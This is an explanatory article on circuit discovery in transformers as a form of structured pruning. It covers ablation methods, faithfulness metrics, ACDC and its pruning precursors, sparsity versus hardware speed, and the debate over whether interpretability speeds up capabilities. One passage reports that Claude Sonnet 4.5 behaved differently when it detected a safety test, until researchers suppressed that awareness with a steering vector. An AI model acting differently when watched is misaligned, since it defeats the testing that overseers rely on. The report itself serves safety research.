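# Circuit discovery as structured pruning and model compression

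## Circuits and pruned models: what is removed, what replaces it, and how the result is judged

Circuit discovery is a technique in interpretability research, which studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A researcher picks one narrow task that a network can do and looks for the smallest part of the network that still does it. In structured pruning, a model compression technique, an engineer removes whole components from a network so that the rest takes less memory or runs faster. Both techniques remove parts of a trained network and check how much worse its output gets. They share much of their mathematics, and several circuit-finding algorithms began as pruning algorithms.

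The resemblance between circuit discovery and pruning bears on the AI safety question of whether tools built to explain models also make them more efficient or more capable. A circuit that keeps 1% of a network usually needs far more than 1% of the network's compute, because of what each method removes, what it puts in place of the removed parts, and how its users judge the result.

### The transformer as a graph

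Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each as a vector, a list of numbers. GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that circuit researchers have studied closely, uses vectors of 768 numbers and passes them through 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and one MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. The MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix to get 3,072 intermediate values, called neurons. It then applies a nonlinear function to each neuron and multiplies the results by a second matrix to get a vector of 768 numbers again.

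Heads and MLPs do not hand their output straight to the next layer. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and each takes that total as its input. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write this out for the i-th layer as

yᵢ = fᵢ(y₀ + y₁ + … + yᵢ₋₁)

where y₀ is the vector that the model starts from and every later y is the output of one layer. The same expansion works for single heads. After the last layer the model converts the total into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary, and the logits into probabilities for the next token.

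Because each component's input is a sum, the model can be represented as a graph. A node is a component, such as a head or an MLP, and an edge from j to i is the term yⱼ, the output of j, in the input of i. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) counts about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small. A circuit is a subgraph, a set of nodes or edges that is enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on one task. A mask specifies the circuit by assigning each removable part a 1 to keep it or a 0 to remove it.

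### A task, and a prompt that breaks it

The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 Small performs this task. A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought a drink for", and the correct continuation is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Across 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The paper attributed most of this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that a name has been repeated, some steer attention away from that name, and some copy the remaining name.

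To see which parts matter, a researcher needs a second prompt, called a corrupted input, that disrupts the task but leaves everything else unchanged. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, use "When John and Mary went to the store, Alex bought a drink for". The grammar, setting and length are the same, but no name repeats, so nothing favours Mary over John. Other corrupted inputs change the correct answer instead of removing it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, replace the second "John" with "Mary", which makes John correct. They prefer such swaps to adding random noise to the input, another common method, because they suspect that noise pushes the model into internal states it never reaches on real text.

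The simplest score on this task is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 Small averages 3.56, a difference that makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Faithfulness, or how closely a circuit's outputs match the full model's, is often measured as the share of the model's average logit difference that the circuit preserves. A circuit averaging 2.67 would score 75%.

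KL divergence compares the two sets of next-token probabilities as a whole. If P(t) is the probability that the full model gives token t and Q(t) is the circuit's, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σₜ P(t) · log(P(t) / Q(t))

which is zero when the two agree on every token and grows as they drift apart. The two scores can come apart. Take invented numbers: the full model gives Mary 0.50 and John 0.01, while a circuit gives them 0.25 and 0.005 and spreads the rest over other words. The ratio between the names is still 50 to 1, so the logit difference has not moved at all, yet the circuit has lost half of its confidence in the right answer. KL divergence registers this, at about 0.15. On the other hand, Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference because it shows up components that push against the right answer, which a bare look at the answer's probability can miss.

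Plain accuracy is a riskier measure than either. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, pruned GPT-2 Small for a task in which the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. When they had removed nearly everything, accuracy jumped back to 100%, probably, they suggest, because a model that always answers "99" is always right.

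### What fills the gap

Removing a part from the graph takes a term out of a sum, and another value has to replace it. Ablation means replacing a part's output with a value that should carry no information about the task.

Zero ablation replaces a part's output with zeros. Wang and colleagues point out that this can disrupt later components, which may rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant offset. Mean ablation uses the part's average output over a set of prompts instead. This removes whatever varies across the set and preserves whatever is constant, so the choice of set matters a good deal. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, because averaging over ordinary IOI prompts would have preserved the information that a name repeats. Interchange ablation uses the value that the same part takes on the corrupted version of the same prompt. In the example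 above, a head outside the circuit would output what it computes when Alex buys the drink.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component can do harm. Deletion removes information about the prompt. Spoofing inserts a value that makes later components respond as if to a different prompt, or puts them in a state that did not arise in training. Only the harm from deletion shows how much the component mattered. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson use optimal ablation, which replaces the component with the constant that does the least damage, found by gradient descent. On IOI, for the median component of GPT-2 Small, this constant did 11.1% of the damage done by zeros, 33.0% of the damage done by means and 88.9% of the damage done by interchange ablation. If these figures are right, most of the damage measured by zero ablation is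 an artefact of inserting zeros.

A faithfulness score depends on the ablation method as well as the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found that no two matched. One difference is whether to ablate nodes or edges. Replacing a node's output changes the input to every later component, whereas replacing an edge changes the input to only one. Wang and colleagues described their IOI circuit in terms of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. Miller and colleagues found that scores for known circuits are highly sensitive to such choices. Some researchers now check more than one kind of ablation. For example, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports its main experiments with zero ablation and repeats them with mean ablation.

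### One optimisation problem

With masks and ablation in hand, both activities come down to the same search. Let m be the mask over n removable parts. The task is to find the m that minimises

average over prompts x of D(x, m) + λ · (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

where D is the damage to the output when the model runs under the mask, and λ is a price on each part kept. Li and Janson define circuit discovery in nearly these terms, over edges, with KL divergence as the damage. Bhaskar and colleagues set a quota instead of a price: minimise the KL divergence, provided that the search removes at least a given share of the edges.

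The best-known pruning method related to circuit discovery is CoFi, from *Structured Pruning Learns Compact and Accurate Models* (2022). It learns mask variables for whole layers, for single heads and for the hidden dimensions inside them. *Transfer Learning for Structured Pruning under Limited Task Data* (2023) describes CoFi as jointly minimising the loss on the target task and a term for the distance from a target size. Circuit discovery with learned masks uses nearly the same objective.

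Nobody can solve it exactly. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads alone allow 2¹⁴⁴ masks, roughly 2 × 10⁴³. Researchers therefore test parts one at a time and drop those that hardly matter, as the circuit-finding algorithm ACDC does. Or they compute an importance score for every part, an estimate of how much its removal would hurt, and keep the top of the list. Or they let each mask value slide between 0 and 1 during the search, so that gradient descent can adjust it, and round at the end. In this last case a part with normal output a and replacement ã contributes

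m · a + (1 − m) · ã

to the components that read it. Set ã to zero and this is a standard pruning mask. If ã is the value from the corrupted prompt, it is a mask for finding circuits.

### Where the two part company

Circuit discovery and pruning differ in several ways, including what they substitute for a removed part. Pruning usually substitutes zeros because its purpose is to eliminate the part. One exception is FLAP, a pruning method that Andersen and colleagues adapt, which adds a constant to each layer to compensate for what it cuts. This is similar to mean ablation.

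Circuit searches and general-purpose pruning also use different prompts. A circuit search averages over prompts from one task, often a few hundred examples built from a handful of templates. García-Carrasco and colleagues, for example, used batches of 150 for IOI. Pruning a general-purpose model requires averaging over broad text, because it may remove abilities that the data never exercises. CoFi falls between the two because it is designed to compress a model for one task.

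Then there is the damage term. A pruner normally wants low loss, that is, right answers. A circuit is supposed to account for what the model does, errors included. García-Carrasco and colleagues have a nice case of the conflict. On a task of completing three-letter acronyms, one of their pruned versions of GPT-2 Small scored 99.9%, about nine points above the original. As compression this is a free improvement. As an explanation of GPT-2 Small it has a flaw, because the original gets some acronyms wrong and the pruned model no longer shows why. (Pruners blur the line when they add distillation, which trains the smaller model to imitate the larger one. CoFi does this.)

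Circuit discovery also freezes the weights, the learned numbers in the model's matrices, because if they changed during the search, the result would describe a different model. Many pruning methods instead train the weights during pruning, or after it in a step called recovery training. *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models* (Xia, Lion and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. It penalizes certain blocks of weights while the model is still in training, so that the remaining weights can adapt to losing them. When the same patterns were imposed on a finished model, performance could drop sharply.

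Circuit papers report sparsity as the share of edges or nodes removed, while engineers care about parameters, memory and latency (the time a model takes to respond). Removing a large share of edges or nodes does not necessarily reduce these by a similar amount.

### Why sparsity is not speed

The MLP in one layer of GPT-2 Small has two matrices with a total of 2 × 768 × 3,072 = 4,718,592 weights, excluding biases. Each of the 3,072 neurons has 768 weights in the first matrix and 768 in the second.

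Structured pruning removes whole neurons. Removing 1,024 of them shrinks both matrices from 3,072 to 2,048 along one side. This leaves 3,145,728 weights and a third fewer multiplications, in two ordinary matrices that any software can handle. Unstructured pruning sets scattered individual weights to zero. Zeroing a random third leaves the same number of nonzero weights, but the matrices keep their original shape. An ordinary dense kernel, the routine that multiplies matrices on a graphics chip (GPU), still processes all 4,718,592 entries, including the zeros, so it runs no faster.

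A special kernel could skip the zeros, but it must then store the positions of the remaining weights and fetch them from scattered places in memory. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* why this rarely makes language models faster. With half of the weights removed, the stored positions can take up as much space as the weights themselves. The fastest units on current GPUs accept sparse matrices only in a fixed 2:4 pattern, with two non-zero weights in every four. Quality also collapses if many more weights are removed. On a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, the pruning method Wanda raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error on text, where lower is better) from 5.47 to 7.79 at 50% weight sparsity and to 214.9 at 70%. They report that no earlier sparse kernel was faster than the standard dense one at 50% sparsity. According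 to *Unified Static-Dynamic Pruning for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), Flash-LLM, one of the better-known sparse kernels, loads the weights in compressed form, rebuilds dense blocks on the chip and multiplies those, so it saves no arithmetic.

Lu and colleagues do report a faster kernel, which they claim is the first to beat dense multiplication at this sparsity on GPUs with high-bandwidth memory. It packs most of the surviving weights into the 2:4 pattern, moves most of the overflow into empty slots, and leaves under 1% to a conventional sparse format. Their tests cover an H100 GPU, small batches, and sparsity of 50% to 70%, so they don't include the random third in the MLP example. Sparsity alone therefore doesn't bring speed with ordinary software, but purpose-built kernels can gain speed from it in some cases. Xia and colleagues instead train models into patterns that suit the hardware: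 solid blocks, whole rows or columns, or N non-zero weights in every M. Such patterns can make the model worse, though. In Lu and colleagues' table, pruning the same Llama model with Wanda gives a perplexity of 11.6 with the 2:4 pattern, against 7.79 with scattered zeros at the same sparsity.

Removing edges is less useful for compression than removing scattered weights, because an edge has no weights of its own. If a circuit drops the edge from component j to component i, but j still feeds another component and i still takes other inputs, both must stay, with all their matrices. A circuit can therefore drop nearly all of a model's edges and remove very few parameters. García-Carrasco and colleagues prune nodes instead because, they argue, transformers run as a few large parallel multiplications, with no efficient way to leave out a single connection.

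### Which parts can really be deleted

Even for nodes, whether removal can make the model smaller or faster depends on what replaces the node's output. In experiments, researchers usually ablate a part of the model with a hook, which is code that intercepts the part's output and overwrites it. The hook leaves the part in place and makes the model run slightly slower.

If a part's output is replaced by its mean, the part can be deleted from the model. The mean is computed in advance and is the same 768 numbers for every prompt, so an engineer can write it into the layer as a constant added to the residual stream. For an MLP, this replaces 4,718,592 weights with 768. For a head, it replaces 4 × 768 × 64 = 196,608 weights with 768, and constants from several heads in one layer merge into a single vector. Zero ablation needs no constant, and the optimal constants of Li and Janson could be written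 into the layer in the same way. However, a mean taken separately for each token position, as in the work of Wang and colleagues, only makes sense for prompts that share a template.

Interchange ablation replaces a removed part's output with whatever that part computes on a corrupted prompt, so the replacement changes with every prompt and the part must still be run to get it. Conmy and colleagues first run the unmodified model on the corrupted input and store all its activations, then run the circuit on the clean input, taking the replacements from the stored activations. Evaluating the circuit therefore requires two prompts and a full run of the original model in addition to the circuit's own run. In deployment there would be no second prompt, since a user who asks about John and Mary does not supply a version with Alex. Li and Janson also worry that the corrupted prompt shares most of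 its words with the clean one, so the "removed" parts may still supply useful information.

A circuit found with interchange ablation may not work once the rest of the model is deleted. García-Carrasco and colleagues report that pruning everything outside a circuit found by existing methods "yields disastrous results". Their own procedure tests each node by replacing it with the same constant that will take its place in the pruned model. Using means on IOI, it removed 72% of GPT-2 Small's parameters (not counting the embedding tables that turn tokens into vectors and back) and kept 96.5% accuracy. Using zeros on the acronym task, they could not get far past a 20% reduction before accuracy collapsed. The parameters are actually deleted, so the pruned model is smaller and faster, but it can only complete one sentence template of fixed length. They compare it with a small model distilled from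 the same few examples, which scored about 2% on IOI, a result they attribute to the lack of training data.

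## The claim that interpretability tools speed up AI development, and how to test it

Some people in AI safety worry that tools for understanding models will help companies build stronger models sooner. Their concern is with the tools in general, since a pruned GPT-2 Small that can only complete one sentence template has no commercial use.

The argument has three steps. First, engineers improve language models largely by trial and error, changing the design or the data, training again and comparing scores. Second, a tool that shows which parts of a model do what would work like a debugger, which helps software engineers see where code goes wrong, and engineers with good debuggers build better systems. Third, automation reduces the labor needed to use such a tool. Researchers traced the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small by hand, which nobody will do for every task and every new model, but an algorithm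 that finds circuits unaided could run on all of them.

Interpretability tools are less useful than the comparison with a debugger suggests. A programmer who finds the faulty line can rewrite it, but an engineer who learns that an attention head copies names has no obvious edit to make, because the head's function is encoded in 196,608 learned numbers. The automation step is also weakly supported for now. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe fine-grained analysis of the largest models as expensive and sometimes intractable.

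### Who makes the argument

*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a post by plex, gives a short version of the claim. Landing a rocket on a chosen part of the Moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city, and plex suspects that interpretability has a similar double use. In plex's view, even a partial understanding of a model's internals lets AI companies find and fix inefficiencies in them. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a broader attack on the field, also warns that interpretability good enough to help with safety could well help make AI systems more capable.

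Others have tried to identify which interpretability work is risky. *The risk reward tradeoff of interpretability research* advises researchers to move to safer topics, inside the field or outside it. Another proposed rule of thumb treats a project as dangerous if it clarifies how a model thinks without providing a reliable way to change that thinking, and as less dangerous if it also provides a way to steer the model. This rule is hard to reconcile with the debugging argument. A company that wants a better product needs to change its model as well as understand it, so a tool that does both should be more useful.

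The best-known discussion of whether to publish this kind of work is *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* It argues that no general rule works, because the decision depends on how much a result helps alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) compared with how much it helps capabilities. It recommends circulating riskier results among a few trusted people and organisations first, and publishing the rest widely.

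In the comments on *Interpretability externalities case study*, a post about one supposed example of the speed-up, a critic of the field argues that any advance can help either alignment or capabilities, but that capabilities will get most of the benefit because alignment is harder and has fewer people working on it. A reply points out that if capabilities researchers already have many ways forward, one more may help them little, while a workable idea may help alignment researchers a great deal if they have none. So the relative size of the two groups matters less than whether interpretability gives capabilities researchers something they would not have found anyway.

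### The critics, and a defender who agrees with the premise

A commenter under plex's post replied that, as far as they knew, nobody had used interpretability to make a major contribution to capabilities that would not have happened without it. The commenter also warned against treating the paper that introduces a technique as the main evidence that the technique is any good. They found it unsurprising that labs fund interpretability for other reasons, since it offers well-defined projects with quick feedback.

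Another participant offered to bet against this. Work like that of Chris Olah, a founder of the field, has shaped how many people picture neural networks, and presumably some of their engineering decisions too. A good linear algebra textbook has the same sort of real influence, even though nobody can point to the results. The original commenter doubted that the most important intuitions came from interpretability, and added that understanding mechanisms has a poor record as a research strategy in machine learning. The commenter expected better interpretability to help capabilities eventually, but wasn't sure it would help more than working on capabilities directly.

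Olah reportedly expected interpretability to bring safety benefits before it sped up AI development. The discussion around *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a post from his time leading a team at OpenAI, gives the reasoning. Designing models from an understanding of their parts has to compete with ordinary training and with automated search through thousands of possible designs. Both were far ahead, so interpretability would have to improve a lot before it accelerated anything, and by then it would already be useful in other ways. The best candidate for a capabilities success at the time was a study of checkerboard patterns in generated images, and even that did more to make models behave as intended than to raise a benchmark score. A second argument in the same discussion accepts that interpretability may lead to powerful AI sooner. If the faster route is also the safer one, even developers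 who care only about speed will take it, which the argument counts as a good outcome.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, takes nearly the opposite position on the facts. Potts, an interpretability researcher who wants the field to improve models, thinks it already has. His examples begin in 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of inspecting an image classifier to find a better one. More recently, he writes, the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to the transformer, and the discovery of register tokens improved vision transformers. He also answers the point about track records with research on how transformers represent word order. Researchers found limits in the original scheme that scaling up would not have overcome, and replaced it with schemes that helped make very long prompts possible.

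Some of this disagreement is about what counts as interpretability. Potts includes free-form analysis of how networks behave, much of which engineers would do under any name. By that definition the field has obviously helped AI development, but it doesn't follow that circuit tools have. He also shows that improvements followed findings, whereas the commenter asked whether the improvements would have happened without them. Potts concedes that he still can't point to a case in which interpretability made AI safer. If he is right about both the improvements and the lack of a safety success, the order Olah expected has so far been reversed.

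The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues slightly complicates that verdict. It describes how researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that behaved differently when it detected signs of a safety test. They suppressed this awareness with a steering vector, a direction added to the model's internal activations, to see how the model behaved without it. This was a practical gain for safety testing, but a steering vector is not a circuit, and this one didn't make the model cheaper or more capable.

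### Hungry Hungry Hippos

The most common example in this debate is H3, an architecture from *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022). A commenter on the case study said that alarm about H3 was one reason for the post on whether to publish.

H3 starts from a finding about transformers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) describes a small circuit that continues repeated patterns. If the text has contained A followed by B, and A appears again, the circuit predicts B. An earlier head marks each position with the token just before it. The induction head then attends to an earlier position whose mark matches the current token, and raises the logit of the token there. Olsson and colleagues argued that such heads account for most of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without further training.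 *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) notes that the full account covers only models with two attention layers and no MLPs.

Fu and colleagues wanted to know why state space models were worse at language than transformers. A transformer compares every token with every earlier one, so the cost grows with the square of the text's length. A state space model instead carries a fixed-size summary x from token to token:

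xᵢ = A·xᵢ₋₁ + B·uᵢ

yᵢ = C·xᵢ + D·uᵢ

where u is the input, y is the output, and the model learns the matrices. Its cost grows almost in proportion to length, and generating the next token requires only the current summary. But everything the model will need later has to fit into x.

Fu and colleagues turned the induction finding into two tests. In the first, the model reads 30 tokens and must recall which token followed a special marker earlier. In the second, associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" again and must answer "2". Two-layer attention models scored 100% on both. Gated State Spaces (GSS), an existing design made for language, scored 6.8% on the first test, where guessing gives 5%, and 78% on the second. S4D, another existing design, scored 35.6% and 86%. Fu and colleagues concluded that GSS and S4D lacked the ability to remember the token that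 follows a given event and to compare tokens across the text.

They built a layer that has both:

Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

Q, K and V are three projections of the input, and ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The shift component stores the last few tokens by moving each one down a slot, so that [a, b, c] becomes [0, a, b]. When the layer processes "2", the shift component still holds the preceding "a", and the inner multiplication passes the 2 to the diagonal component, which stores it for the rest of the text. When "a" appears again, the multiplication by Q outputs the stored 2. An induction head does the same with attention. H3 scored 100% and 99.8% on the two tasks.

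Results on ordinary text are more mixed. Fu and colleagues trained models of about 125 million parameters on the same 50 billion tokens and compared their perplexity.

| Model | No attention layers | Two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 | not reported |
| GSS | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer (attention in every layer) | 20.6 | – |

Without attention, H3 closes 3.0 points of the 3.4-point gap between GSS and the transformer, a large gain for a design based on two toy tasks. The headline result, though, was that H3 with two attention layers beat the transformer by 1.0 point. GSS with two attention layers beat it by 0.8, so most of that advantage came from mixing the two kinds of layer.

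The speed results have even less to do with induction heads. A hybrid H3 model with 1.3 billion parameters generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar transformer, because state space models need only their current summary to generate the next token. Fu and colleagues also wrote FlashConv, a routine that speeds up training for any state space model. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of these architectures, credits H3 with closing most of the gap with transformers in language modeling and calls FlashConv a direct predecessor of later hardware-aware routines. So H3 did influence later work, but partly through engineering unrelated to circuits.

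Fu and colleagues credit Olsson and colleagues, and they seem to have used the finding to decide what to test for. It is harder to tell how much their work would have differed without it. They trace associative recall to a 2016 paper on neural network memory, six years before the induction heads paper, and the multiplications in the layer come from linear attention, an earlier attempt to reduce the computation that attention requires.

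Researchers worked out the induction circuit by studying small models by hand, and other researchers read about it and designed the H3 layer. None of them used an algorithm to search for circuits, and H3 came out before ACDC did. H3 therefore supports the view that understanding a mechanism can inspire a design, but it can't show that automating the search for circuits speeds up AI development.

### Five questions for any claimed gain

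H3 could serve both sides of the debate because "interpretability helped" can mean so many things. A more specific test asks five questions of each case:

1. Did the work use a circuit tool?
2. Did anyone measure a gain?
3. Did the gain beat a matched baseline?
4. Did it hold beyond a toy task?
5. Has anyone adopted or reproduced it?

The claim is that automated tools speed up development, so a case counts only if somebody ran a method that scores or selects parts of a model by their role in a behaviour, and then used the output. Inspiration from interpretability doesn't count, so H3 fails the test. A test this strict will miss interpretability's diffuse influence, like that of a textbook, which may be considerable but which nobody has found a way to measure.

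A gain means an improvement such as lower memory use, shorter response times on actual hardware, or higher accuracy. The share of edges removed does not count as a gain.

The matched baseline matters most, because large networks tolerate a lot of damage. Suppose a team removes the 30% of a model's attention heads that are least important in some circuit, trains the remainder briefly and keeps 95% of the original accuracy. If removing a random 30% and training for just as long keeps 94%, using the circuit gained only one percentage point, or nothing if repeated runs vary by that much. The pruned model's accuracy alone can't show whether the circuit helped. When researchers pruned a general model down to its Python abilities, random pruning did as well as pruning by attribution scores.

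Random removal is the weakest baseline. Magnitude pruning, which removes the parts with the smallest weights, is almost as simple and needs no knowledge of what any part does. A fair comparison removes the same kind of part in the same quantity and allows the same recovery training, since enough training can repair a bad choice. The methods should also use the same data. A circuit method uses examples of the task to score the parts and magnitude pruning does not, so an advantage over magnitude pruning may come from the examples. Testing this requires a third method that uses the same examples but a cruder score. The GSS hybrid served as a similar control for H3. It had the same size, training data and number of attention layers, and comparing against it reduced H3's advantage from 1.0 points to 0.2.

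Circuit methods are built around toy tasks, which is a problem when testing for gains that matter to AI development. A prompt template with one right answer makes a circuit easy to find and the model easy to shrink, because nearly everything the model knows is irrelevant to the template. A gain that matters has to hold on varied text and, preferably, in larger models. H3 does fairly well by this standard. Fu and colleagues went from 20-token puzzles to language models with 2.7 billion parameters, which reached a perplexity of 5.4 on a large mixed text collection, compared with 5.7 for a public transformer of the same size.

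Checking whether others have adopted or reproduced a result guards against the optimism of people testing their own method. A commenter on the H3 case study knew of several earlier papers that credited interpretability for an advance, but of no such advance that had lasted as models grew. Adoption is a noisy signal, though, because the ideas a lab pursues depend partly on its leaders' tastes and on who is free to work on them. A good method can therefore go unused for years. Labs also keep much of their engineering private. For these reasons, an independent reproduction counts as much as adoption in this test, and a "no" means only that nobody has publicly shown either.

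## From head pruning to automated circuit discovery: ACDC and its pruning baselines

In their 2023 ACDC paper, Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two circuit finders they had adapted from pruning-based methods. One is built around an importance score computed from a derivative. This calculation dates to the 1980s, when engineers wanted smaller networks and some also hoped they would be easier to understand.

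### Importance scores before transformers

Mozer and Smolensky (1988), in *Skeletonization*, proposed removing the least relevant units from a network, partly to improve learning and partly to describe the network's behaviour as a minimal set of rules. According to Reed and Marks (1999), in the textbook *Neural Smithing*, Mozer and Smolensky defined a unit's relevance as the error without the unit minus the error with it. Measuring this directly would take a separate test for every unit, so they gave each unit a gate, or mask, set to 1 for normal operation and 0 for removal. They then estimated the unit's relevance from the derivative of the error with respect to its gate.

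In 1989 Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, scored the individual weights of a network that read handwritten digits. They also considered deleting each weight in turn and measuring the error again, and rejected this as far too laborious. They predicted the effect with a Taylor series, which estimates a function near a point from its derivatives at that point. If deletion changes the weights by δu, the error changes by about

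δE ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ·δuᵢ + ½ Σᵢ hᵢᵢ·δuᵢ² + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ hᵢⱼ·δuᵢ·δuⱼ

where g is the slope of the error and h its curvature. A trained network sits at a minimum of the error, where the slope is zero, so the g term vanishes. Le Cun and colleagues also dropped the last sum, which covers interactions between pairs of weights, because the full set of curvatures for their 2,600 parameters had 6.5 million entries. Setting weight k to zero means δuₖ = −uₖ, which leaves a score of ½·hₖₖ·uₖ².

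Deleting weights by this score raised the error much less than deleting the smallest weights. Random deletion raised it so much that its curve didn't fit on the chart. With retraining, the network could lose about 60% of its parameters and perform almost as well as before. They also charted the scores for an earlier version with 10,000 parameters, saw that large groups of weights could be removed, and cut out a whole layer. Redesign by hand shrank the network by a factor of four, and automatic deletion then shrank it by a further factor of more than two. The final network ran significantly faster and was slightly more accurate.

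In this early case, a tool that showed which parts of a network mattered led to a better network, and there were baselines for comparison. But the network only recognised digits, so the scores measured each weight's contribution to everything the network did, whereas a circuit tool would measure its contribution to one behaviour among many.

Three years later, Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, restored the interaction terms. They also noted that a weight could be fixed at a constant other than zero, much as mean ablation fixes a component's output. On a small benchmark generated by logical rules, they cut a network from 58 weights to 14 with no loss of accuracy. They thought the original rules could be recovered from a network this simple, which would help answer the complaint that neural networks are unintelligible. But Conmy and colleagues later described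 progress towards interpretability through pruning as limited.

### A gradient score for attention heads

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) pruned attention heads from a translation model and from BERT, a Google language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, further trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Removing a single head usually had little effect. Of the 96 heads in one part of the translation model, only eight made a statistically significant difference when removed, and in four of those cases the translations improved.

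To remove many heads at once, they needed a ranking. Their score comes from the same kind of Taylor series, cut off after the first term. Let a mask value m again mix a head's normal output a with its replacement ã, as m·a + (1 − m)·ã. The loss L then depends on m, and a straight-line estimate of the effect of moving m from 1 to 0 is

L(removed) − L(intact) ≈ −∂L/∂m

Raising m by a small amount moves the mixture by that amount times (a − ã). By the chain rule, ∂L/∂m is therefore (a − ã)·∂L/∂a, where the dot between two vectors means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up. This gives

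L(removed) − L(intact) ≈ (ã − a)·∂L/∂a

Michel and colleagues replace heads with zeros, so ã drops out. Their importance score is the average over examples of |a·∂L/∂a|. A forward pass gives a for every head and a backward pass gives ∂L/∂a, so scoring all the heads takes no longer than training on the same examples.

Le Cun and colleagues discarded the first-order term because it vanishes at a minimum, and it nearly vanishes here too. Scaling a head's output has the same effect as scaling the matrix that produces it, so in a fully trained model the derivative averages about zero over the training data. On single examples, though, it can be strongly positive or negative, and Michel and colleagues found it crucial to take the absolute value before averaging so that the examples don't cancel. The score therefore measures how strongly a head affects individual examples in either direction, which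 differs slightly from how much the average loss would rise without the head.

Pruning in order of this score removed 40% of BERT's heads and 20% of the translation model's with no noticeable loss, but performance fell sharply beyond that. The gradient ranking even outperformed ranking heads by the measured effect of removing each one alone.

They then deleted half of BERT's heads outright and timed the model. Its speed rose 17.5% in batches of 16, from 114 to 134 examples per second, and by the same percentage in batches of 64. One example at a time, it rose from 17.0 to 17.3 examples per second, a 1.9% difference, which is smaller than the variation between runs. Half of the heads contain only about a sixth of BERT's parameters, because attention accounts for roughly a third of the total. Deleting half also exceeds the 40% of heads that BERT could lose harmlessly on this task, so the 17.5%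 gain comes with some loss of accuracy. An engineer at the AI company Hugging Face reproduced the work and exposed a bug in the speed comparison, which they corrected.

### How ACDC works

Once researchers have chosen a task, a metric and a set of nodes, they replace activations over and over until only the necessary connections remain. Conmy and colleagues built ACDC to automate this last step:

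1. Run the full model G on the corrupted prompts and store every activation. Start with a circuit H that contains every edge of G.
2. Sort the nodes from the output back to the input, and begin at the output.
3. Take one edge that enters the current node and replace its value with the stored corrupted one.
4. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's. Remove the edge for good if the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ. Otherwise restore it.
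5. Do the same for every other edge that enters the node, then move to the next node.

The test in step 4 is

KL(G‖H without the edge) − KL(G‖H) < τ

Working backwards from the output helps ACDC avoid keeping unnecessary edges. If a node has already lost all its outgoing edges, nothing that enters it can affect the output, so ACDC removes all its incoming edges when it tests them.

The threshold τ limits the damage from each removal but not the total, so a hundred removals that each do slightly less than τ of damage can together do nearly 100τ. The outcome can also depend on the order of testing. On a task involving induction heads, results improved when ACDC tested the heads within a layer in increasing order.

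This is essentially the delete-and-measure procedure that Le Cun and colleagues had ruled out. It is feasible here because GPT-2 Small has far fewer edges than weights and a task needs few prompts. An IOI run with 50 prompts on a coarser graph took eight minutes on an A100 GPU. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took hours.

### Two pruning methods turned into rivals

One baseline was the head importance score of Michel and colleagues, which Conmy and colleagues call HISP and changed in three ways. They replaced the training loss with a task metric. They scored MLPs and each head's query, key and value parts separately, as well as whole heads. They also replaced the zeros with corrupted activations, so (a − ã) took the place of a in the formula.

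The other rival, Subnetwork Probing (SP), began as a way of testing what a language model knows. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property such as part of speech from a model's activations. A good score is ambiguous, because the probe may have learned the task by itself. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, searched BERT for a subnetwork that already did the task, with a simple classification layer on top. Their mask for each part is

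S = σ((log(U / (1 − U)) + θ) / β)

Z = min(1, max(0, 1.2·S − 0.1))

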